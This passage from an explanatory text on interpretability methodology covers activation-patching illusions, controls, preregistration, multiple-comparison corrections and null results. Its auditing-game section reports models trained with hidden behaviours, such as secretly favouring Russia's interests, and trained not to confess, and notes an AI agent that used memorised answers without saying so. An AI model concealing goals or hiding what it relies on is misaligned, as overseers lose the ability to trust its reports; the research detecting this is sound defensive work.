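- *Along the diagonal.* The farm activation lies 4/√2 along the diagonal and the sea activation lies at 0. Moving the sea activation 4/√2 along the diagonal adds 2 to each number and gives (2, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "field".

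The first number differed between the prompts and the second affected the output, but the patch created the link between them. The last result therefore doesn't show that the diagonal carries the model's information about the setting, though it appears to.

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that can't affect later layers and patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second number, and the effect disappears. If the effect remains, that is evidence against the illusion. In the language model GPT-2 Small, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

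### The reply, and where the dispute stands

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the proposed check would reject good directions.

Wu and colleagues used a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had built by hand. It turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues kept only the part of that direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the patch gave 1.8, so this check would label the correct direction an illusion.

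That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the output becomes

1 + (4/√5) × √5 = 5

After rescaling, the correct direction passes, although Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to strengthen their objection. The illusory direction also passes, because the output is a single number and the readable part of any direction points the same way. Since both directions pass, the tiny network can't show whether the check works.

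Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is more serious. In MLP layers, the patches changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the gap between the two names' scores, which can shrink considerably without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues interpreted the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure.

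Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later worked with Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) on a broader study of the problem, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that patched activations often don't resemble anything the network produces naturally. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found such departures with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and patches along learned directions.

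Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range of activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and "pernicious" if it switches on a normally inactive pathway. The same departure can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. In the example, the activation (2, 2) never occurs naturally and switches on such a pathway. The patch still supports the claim that this edit makes the model write "field", but not the claim that the model normally uses the diagonal to choose its output. Researchers still disagree about the word "illusion", but they can measure and report how far a patch takes activations from their natural range.

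### The same answer from another computation

A patch can also carry over more than the researcher intended. Quirke studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One task asked Qwen2.5-7B what time it would be a certain number of hours before or after a given time. Three kinds of evidence suggested that a group of heads, or its leading member, had an important role:

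1. *The heads were needed.* Switching off five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which means dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest fall on any other type of task was 0.486.
2. *Information about the task was readable.* Across the task types, probes on the selected heads in this model identified the type with 77% to 91% accuracy.
3. *The damage was repairable.* With the leading head switched off, restoring its original activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it only while the model answered repaired 6%.

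Quirke tested whether the leading head carries the instruction to add or subtract by copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. Reported alone, this result would look like a successful transfer of addition.

In the same-computation control, both prompts called for the same operation, so the patch had no new operation to transfer. The patch still raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.338, making that answer about 3.8 times as likely. It also raised the probability of other candidate answers, including impossible ones. The patch had apparently carried over the general context of the first prompt.

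Given this comparison, the rise of 1.209 is not evidence that the head transferred addition. The head could still contain information about the operation, since the general effect could hide a small specific one. The comparison also doesn't establish that the control effect is larger, because each type of task had only 25 prompts and Quirke acknowledges that confidence intervals for these tests are incomplete.

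A same-answer control uses two prompts that call for different computations but have the same answer, such as an addition and a multiplication that both give 9. The control is needed because a patch could transfer the answer itself. In another Qwen experiment, pushing along a direction related to choices such as "largest" and "smallest" raised the log-probability of the other prompt's answer by 0.222. Patches between prompts with the same answer had comparable effects, and the push changed no answers on a set of prompts where the model's top answers had been nearly tied.

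None of the heads that Quirke tested this way passed. Some patches did almost nothing, some lowered the score of the answer they should have raised, and others moved the controls as much as the target. However, the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, though it included every model and every task type at least once. The main tests were also limited to attention heads, so an instruction to add could be stored in an MLP block or spread over many components.

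### Held-out inputs

The directions in the dispute over patching came from an optimiser, which adjusts a direction until patching it gives the desired output. Like neurons found by a search, these directions need to be tested on prompts that were not used to find them.

How different the new prompts should be depends on the claim. New names in the same sentence test whether the search overfitted to the old names. Rewritten sentences test whether the finding depends on the template, and a different kind of text tests whether it holds more widely. Quirke cites a 2024 study in which simplified versions of a model matched it on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Wu and colleagues, however, report about 85% success for patches in the language model Alpaca, even on data of a different kind. Quirke's own prompts used fixed templates, so the findings about the heads may not hold when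 the prompts are reworded.

### A positive control

A negative result may only mean that the method could not have found the effect. Quirke tested for this possibility with a function vector, a direction already known to make a model perform a certain task. When prompts didn't specify the task, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80%, so the method can detect a state that supplies a missing instruction.

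The tests on attention heads were harder because the patch had to override an instruction already in the prompt. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector never succeeded. The small arithmetic model is a closer comparison, since its push from 4% to 94% also overrode an instruction. But that push acted on the residual stream, not on an attention head, and Quirke could run the check in only one of three training runs.

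The positive controls therefore don't show that the method would have detected an instruction carried by an attention head in Qwen. It is fair to report that the patches produced no clean transfer, but not that these heads don't carry the operation.

Quirke also pushed Qwen to swap the plus and minus inside problems such as (a + b) × c. The model gave the answer to the swapped problem in 0 of 32 attempts in each direction, so the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 11%. This rules out a large effect for that push, but the test had the same gap as the previous one, because nobody had shown that any push at that layer could change the operation.

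### Networks with a planted mechanism

The most direct way to test a method is to use it on data with a planted answer. Koo and Eddy did this by hiding known motifs in DNA sequences. Heap and colleagues repeated an earlier exercise of this kind for sparse autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from 512 known features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. The autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly, but only if they had enough features of their own and the penalty that keeps most features inactive was neither too weak nor too strong. A researcher can find the right penalty by checking the results against the planted features, but can't do this in a real language model, where the true features are unknown.

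A planted mechanism can also expose a wrong inference. In the hand-built network with the numbers (x, 0, x), the signal is known to travel through the third number, so a patch that works through the first two is using another route. But this network has more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the axes used to describe the three numbers makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They expect such a rotation to be harder in a real model, where it would have to mix activations from different components.

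Failure on a planted mechanism is usually more informative than success. If a method misses features that are sparse, independent of the rest of the network and present in every example set, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Finding them shows that the method works under the assumptions built into the test, which real models may break. In the network with two redundant nodes, for instance, changing one node at a time was enough to identify the full circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that finding the right interventions is an open problem in larger networks, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts.

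Training a small model on a known task is more realistic than building one by hand, but it leaves the mechanism uncertain. All three of Quirke's arithmetic models learned to add and subtract perfectly, but only one formed a strong, compact state at the instruction's position that could be moved to another prompt.

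## Setting criteria in advance and reporting the size of effects

A researcher can run all the right controls and still report a false finding by trying many versions of an experiment and publishing the one that worked. For example, steering a model towards talking about the sea requires choosing the prompts, the layer, the steering strength, the metric, the threshold for success and the example to print. Ten prompts, 32 layers, eight strengths and three metrics already give 7,680 versions. Each may be defensible, so a researcher who adjusts the settings until the effect appears may sincerely believe they were only getting the experiment to work.

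Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far such choices can move a result. The paper reports a simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just seen. Language models showed strong anchoring in some versions, none in others and the reverse in the rest. A researcher could pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present them as a check on robustness. Vaccaro writes about model behaviour, but research on model internals has the same weakness, because another run takes little effort and there are even more settings to vary.

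### What a search finds by chance

Suppose a researcher looks for a sea neuron in a model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, which makes 458,752 candidates. For each neuron, the researcher tests whether its activity differs between sea passages and other passages, using a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even if no neuron has anything to do with the sea, the number that pass will be about

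458,752 × 0.001 ≈ 459

Someone who reads the top examples of 459 neurons and prints the best set will probably have a convincing figure.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each neuron has to pass at

0.05 / 458,752 ≈ 0.00000011

A neuron with a real but modest preference for the sea may fail to meet this demanding threshold. The threshold is also impractical for tests based on shuffled labels. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher would need more than nine million shuffles.

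A less strict method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the first k neurons. Here q is the tolerated share. With q at 10%, the 1,000th p-value has to be below about 0.0002. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends this method for exploratory work, where missing most of the real effects would defeat the purpose.

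Even this guarantee is easy to overstate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a related method and suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The method limits the average share of false positives over many repetitions of the study, so the share in any one study can be higher. Researchers could accurately write that the expected share was at most 10%.

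Alternatively, the researcher can use the first search only to choose candidates and then test them on fresh data. If the researcher tests the best 20 neurons on new passages, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which a real sea neuron should pass easily.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) is a good example. It examines the kind of test that Heap and colleagues used, in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a feature's explanation. Chen suspected that a scorer could do well without reading the explanation. While exploring the data, Chen found a rule that uses only the number of marked words in each passage. Its accuracy on GPT-2 features was 90.5%, averaged over passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. Because the rule came from a search, Chen froze it and preregistered a test on 500 other features, where it scored 90.2%,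 compared with 84.4% for the language models. The result on a small set of Gemma features was inconclusive, so the confirmed claim covers only GPT-2.

Fresh data can also come from new models. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), the researchers trained extra copies of their models from three new random seeds and left them unexamined so they could test later predictions on them.

### Writing the test down first

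Preregistration means committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists took it up in response to growing evidence that many published findings were unreliable. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project that repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who choose to preregister may also differ in other ways.

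Vaccaro's template asks for exact model versions, full prompts, exclusion rules and the history of pilot tests. For a study of a model's internals, the researcher should write down:

1. The sentence they hope to publish, and a result that would count against it.
2. The model version and the prompts, or the rule for generating them.
3. The layers, positions and components they will search, and the correction for the size of the search.
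4. The type of ablation or patch, or the range of steering strengths.
5. The main metric, the smallest effect that would matter, and whether they will count prompts, samples or models.
6. The checks that have to succeed before a result counts at all.
7. Everything they have already tried.
8. How they will choose the examples to print, such as taking the first five or a random five.

A plan needs more than two possible verdicts. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of whether models compute intermediate values, records one gain of 6.4 percentage points as "unclear" because it fell below the threshold of 8.25, and another test as "unscorable" because a sanity check failed. Without these categories, the researchers might have been tempted to call the gain a success and the unscorable test a negative result.

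*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) goes further and fixes the wording of the claim for every outcome before the data exist, so nobody can choose a stronger verb after seeing a good result. All three of the study's first-stage tests failed, and the researchers had to use the sentences they had written for failure. Another preregistered study, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), found the opposite of its prediction.

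Researchers also need a way to prove when they wrote the plan. Many publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan's file. If anyone edits the file, the code computed from it changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) publishes a hash but acknowledges that only its private repository records the time. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan matches the original, but not that the plan was written before the experiment, whereas a public registry would let them check both.

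Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they mark them. Chen puts a dagger next to each one. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* distinguishes between preregistered tests, pilots, exploratory analyses, and analyses that the researchers thought of late but wrote a decision rule for before seeing the result.

Jacopin's September study of rhymes shows how to change a criterion openly. Jacopin predicted that injecting random features would raise the probability of the target word no more than tenfold. The prediction failed in two of three cases because these injections made common words such as "that" 10 to 200 times more likely, though still very unlikely. Jacopin reported the failure and switched to a limit on the probability itself. The new limit is more sensible, but passing it is weaker evidence because Jacopin chose it after seeing the data.

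The study also shows that a preregistered metric can be misleading. Jacopin planned to count lines that ended in the injected rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, steering raised this count from 21 to 38 of 720 lines. But steering also inserted the word "around" into most lines, and a line that merely repeated it at the end counted as a new rhyme. Among lines without the injected word, the count fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin labelled this recount exploratory and printed the results under all six criteria, including the original one.

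Preregistration still seems useful when experiments are cheap because, as Vaccaro argues, low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works. Vaccaro is replying to an objection from economists who simulate people with language models, that it is hard to see the benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because readers can reproduce the final version but can't see the abandoned ones. A more serious objection is that a researcher could explore freely and then register only the winning version. Asking for the pilot history makes this harder, although a dishonest researcher could still lie.

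### Four numerical bars

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a small transformer. The network has about 104,000 parameters, reads sequences of brackets, and tracks how deeply they are nested and whether they match. McCann first applied the thresholds to one trained network, then checked whether the explanation of that network also held for four others trained from different seeds.

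| What the bar compares | Threshold | First network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 3 of 4 pass |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

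The first network met three of the four criteria, but as McCann explains, it could not have failed those three. The explanation was the network with labels on its parts, so its weights matched exactly. For the other two of those three criteria, McCann had planned to predict each component's effect with attribution patching, a quick approximation. Its predictions were poor in all five networks, and in three they were negatively correlated with the real effects. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from rounding. The replacement is more accurate, but comparing its predictions with the measured effects tests the code rather than the explanation.

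McCann learned more from the failures. The network missed the threshold for output probabilities by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing it. Most of the error came from the output for nesting depth, where the network spreads its probability between neighbouring depths.

The failures in the other networks led to the paper's main idea. These networks behaved almost identically to the first, and by a standard measure 98% of their sparse autoencoder features had a match in it. Yet an autoencoder trained on the first network reconstructed the others' activations worse than always guessing the average. McCann found that rotating one network's activations to line up with the other's almost entirely fixed the reconstruction, and saw a similar pattern in nine small Pythia language models. Researchers who claim that two models "share a feature" should therefore say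 whether anyone has tried using the feature in the second model. Even with the rotation, the result for weights still missed its bar by a factor of more than 200.

McCann reports changing the training penalty, the prediction method, the source of the explanation and the number of test samples, but describes the change to the penalty as the project's only deviation from the original plan. The changes would have been easier to judge in a single list.

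Before setting a criterion, a researcher should check that a wrong explanation would fail it. McCann checked two of the criteria this way by damaging the network's output for nesting depth. The damaged network's divergence was 977 times that of the real network, so the divergence criterion can detect at least one serious error.

### Absolute values, baselines and behaviour

A preregistered test can establish that an effect exists and still mislead readers about its size. Jacopin tried to make models write a chosen rhyme word by steering them just before the rhyme. The table gives four of the results, each at the steering strength that worked best.

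| Model | Probability before | Rise | Probability after | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00000005 | 9,974,880-fold | 0.48 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000001 | 806,260-fold | 0.85 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller transcoder | 0.0000003 | 33,860-fold | 0.009 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, larger transcoder | 0.00000003 | 157-fold | 0.000005 | 1 |

Even after the word's probability rises 33,860-fold, the model would write it less than once in a hundred attempts. The ratios also rank the models in the wrong order. Gemma's is 12 times as large as Llama's, although the word was much more likely in Llama after steering. Jacopin therefore calls an effect behavioural only if the probability reaches at least 0.1, and "logit-only" if it stays below 0.001, where the word would hardly ever appear in sampled text.

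The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and in one case every increase above 1 made the effect weaker. Using a single strength throughout would have understated most of the effects. But choosing the best strength for each model is another search, so a researcher should either publish the results at every strength or choose the strength using separate prompts.

The choice of feature mattered even more. In the Qwen model with the smaller transcoder, Jacopin first injected the feature that best matched the rhyme group, and the probability rose 3.5-fold. Injecting the feature closest to the target word produced the 33,860-fold rise. For another rhyme, the broader feature worked about three times better, so there was no general rule for picking the right one. A published result from one hand-picked feature could easily have been thousands of times larger or smaller with a different feature.

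It is therefore best to report the probability before and after the intervention, along with what the model wrote. A fair sentence for the third row of the table would be: "Steering raised the probability of the target word from 0.0000003 to 0.009, which is too low to change most of the model's output."

### Counting prompts instead of samples

A researcher who samples 20 continuations from each of five prompts has 100 lines of text but may have little more information than five lines would give. Continuations of the same prompt share its topic, its wording and whatever else makes the intervention easy or hard. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two samples from the same prompt, the effective number of independent samples is

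n / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of samples and s is the number per prompt. With ρ at 0.5, the 100 lines are worth 100/10.5, or about 9.5. More sampling barely helps, since even a thousand lines per prompt would be worth only about ten.

In one of Jacopin's tests, injecting a word into Gemma lowered the number of lines with the original rhyme from 220 to 164 of 720. The p-value was 0.001, below the threshold of 0.0042 set by correcting for 12 planned tests. But the 720 lines came from only four prompts, and the effect did not have the same sign in all of them. Jacopin rightly declined to treat the drop as a disrupted plan. If each prompt counts as one observation, four prompts can't produce a significant result on a simple sign test, because all four would change in the same direction by chance 12.5% of the time. With six prompts, the chance would be about 3%.

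The right unit to count depends on the claim. Sampled completions of the poem are enough to support "steering changes how this model finishes this poem". A claim about poems in general needs many poems, and a claim about how models of a certain kind learn to rhyme needs several separately trained models.

### Finding what someone else has hidden

Even with a fixed metric, researchers who know what they hope to find may interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it. A blind test prevents this. In an auditing game, for example, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour tries to identify it. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a tool is usually measured by how much better the same investigator does with it than without it.

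*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such games, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, and another secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models had also learned not to confess. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model that knew the answer judged whether any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

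With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because this produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

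A single case, reported alone, could have made the sparse autoencoder look much more impressive. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, on the same model, another tool for reading activations succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two tools that used only prompts succeeded in 15.

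Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, show why the comparison without the tool matters. They trained 720 models to follow hidden rules, such as buying a car only if it has certain features. A predictor used ten of a model's decisions to predict others. When the models gave no explanations, the predictor was right 75.0% of the time with no tool, 74.9% with sparse autoencoder features and 73.3% with circuit tracing. Researchers who reported only the 74.9% might have credited the autoencoder with revealing the rule. The best method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision, reached 79.7%.

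Success in a blind test may still depend on how the team hid the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different training methods to give small models the same odd behaviours, such as a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They matched how often the models showed each behaviour, yet the tools' success varied greatly with the training method. The behaviours were often harder to find when the team had mixed them into a model's ordinary training data, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviours arise. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined these models and those from *Pando* and also found that the training method affected what the tools recovered.

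A researcher could cheaply test a claim about a sea neuron in the same way. A colleague could show someone the activations of 20 unlabeled neurons on ordinary text and ask which is the sea neuron. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, so the test would be worth repeating with several people and sets of neurons.

### Judging explanations written by AI agents

AI agents now run experiments on models and explain the results, often faster than people can check the explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses, and asked it to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those of the original researchers. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set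 of results and asked for an answer in one step.

Agreement with experts was a poor standard, partly because the experts' labels were not always right. One analysis had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent by its agreement with the experts would have penalized it for a reasonable doubt.

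Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the team asked about the indirect-object circuit without providing any data, Claude listed specific attention heads and their roles. During the experiment, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed the memorisation. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing the circuit too.

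The team mixed real experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether the agent relied on its memory. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent was using the evidence. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have picked out the real results or relied on memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

The team proposes a measure that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged close to zero on most tasks. The measure is a useful check on the grouping, but it doesn't test the descriptions, since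 an agent could group the right heads and describe them wrongly. The evidence for the measure also rests partly on its agreement with expert labels whose reliability the team questions.

For explanations of single features, Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score a rule can achieve without using the explanation. Chen gave one such rule the number of words marked in the passages that didn't activate the feature, and it scored 96.9% on GPT-2, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Shuffling the explanations among features is another good check. On passages without these accidental clues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's.

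## Publishing null results

A null result is a test that did not find the effect it looked for. Suppose a researcher steers a model with the output vector of a suspected sea neuron on 100 unrelated prompts, and the model never mentions the sea. The neuron may have no such effect, but the steering may also have been too weak, or the code may have had a bug. How much readers can learn from the result depends on how well the researcher can rule out the last two explanations.

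### What a failed search can rule out

The researcher should state how large an effect the test could have detected. If steering works on a fraction r of prompts, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 trials, the limit is about 3%. The claim "Steering with this neuron never produces the sea" is therefore too strong, because a neuron that worked on 1% of prompts would still fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials. A two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit for 100 trials, 3.6%.

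These limits assume independent trials. Repeated samples from only five prompts may provide little more information than five independent trials, for which the limit is 45%.

As a positive control, the researcher could steer with a neuron in the same layer that is known to change the topic, using the same prompts. Ideally, that neuron's effect should be about as small as the one the researcher wants to rule out, since a test that detects a large effect may still miss a small one.

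The researcher also needs to check that the intervention did something. Jacopin's steering of whole lines passed this check, since the injected word appeared in most of them even though the rhyme stayed the same. Ablating a neuron that is already at zero on every test prompt fails it, because the output can't change, whatever the neuron does on other text.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence that two things are equal. It recommends leaving inconclusive results inconclusive and stating what further measurement would settle the question.

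### Four verdicts

A report of a failed search can use one of four verdicts, each of which needs different evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid test | A check failed, such as the positive control | "Our code also failed to steer with a neuron known to work, so we draw no conclusion about the sea neuron." |
| Not recovered | The checks succeeded, but the search could have missed the effect in another place or form | "We found no effect at one layer and one strength. We did not try others." |
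| Bounded below x | The checks succeeded, the method can detect effects of about size x, and there were enough independent trials | "Steering produced the sea on 0 of 100 prompts, so the rate on such prompts is probably below 3%." |
| Refuted | A valid test contradicted something that the claim has to predict | "The claim was that the model cannot mention the sea without this neuron. With the neuron ablated, it did so on 96 of 100 prompts." |

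Whether a researcher can report "refuted" depends on the claim. One rhyming model in which nothing at the line break affects the rhyme would refute "every model that rhymes plans at the line break". No finite search can refute "some part of this model plans its rhymes", because the plan could be in a form that nobody looked for. A researcher can only bound the effect of particular components. For the same reason, Jacopin's search through transcoder features could support only "not recovered".

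### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a real advance, they should help with some task that people already cared about.

The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden in jailbreaks. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

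The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation vector. The team expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and predicted that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar prompts. Instead, the linear probe did better. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

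The team then trained the autoencoders further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. It also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalise.

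This null result is informative because the linear probe was a positive control. The probe, which needs little compute, detected harmful intent from the activations, so the information was there. The result refutes the team's prediction for these autoencoders and this task, but it doesn't explain the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. The team wrote that it had become less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe.

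One reader raised a related objection in a comment on the post. A linear probe trained on human labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a human concept, whereas an autoencoder might find the model's own, slightly different concept. The reader suggested testing whether autoencoder features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a good objection to reading the result as proof that the features are not real, but a weaker one to the team's main conclusion, which was about usefulness.

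The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team fixed this flaw, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.

After the project, the team deprioritized fundamental research on autoencoders and turned to other subjects, such as models trained to be deceptive. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, but it kept them as a tool. Smith and colleagues said their own result would not have justified the change without similar failures elsewhere.

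### What later work upheld and revised

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure on a much wider range of tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 datasets and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary types of probe improved performance. With plenty of data, the procedure for selecting the best probe chose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no benefit on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

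Both studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, so a flaw in that collection would affect both. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with different autoencoders.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with few features (0.69 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%. These results support the earlier doubts and suggest that the usual scores could not have revealed the problem.

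The Google DeepMind post also praised linear probes as cheap and effective. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) largely confirmed this for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But the score of 0.999 had come from one kind of unfamiliar prompt, and the paper found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, so the team had to design new types of probe.

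Later work partly overturned a separate null result on steering. In 2025, a benchmark called AxBench found that autoencoders steered models worse than simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the feature labels, written by a language model, were at fault. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. They also chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than asking the model to mention the topic.

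The original result therefore depended on the labels and settings as well as the autoencoders. The new result is also limited, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that best matched a tag. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular topic may not find a feature that matches it well.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind still considered autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for. It also noted a study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

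### How unpublished failures inflate the record

Kantamneni and colleagues noted in early 2025 that they could find few negative results about autoencoders and knew of only two on practical tasks. When few failures are published, a false claim can look well supported even if every experiment was done honestly.

Suppose twenty teams independently test a false claim, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team will find the effect, and the chance that at least one does is

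1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If twenty teams test a claim and only the one that gets a significant result publishes, readers don't learn about the nineteen failures. They would need all twenty results to see that one success is what we would expect by chance at a 5% significance threshold.

Suppose a field has 100 claims, ten of them true, and twenty competent teams test each one. Nearly every true claim will get a positive paper, but so will about 58 of the 90 false ones. About 85% of the claims with published support would then be false. Twenty teams rarely test the same claim, but a single team can cause the same problem by trying twenty layers and reporting the best one.

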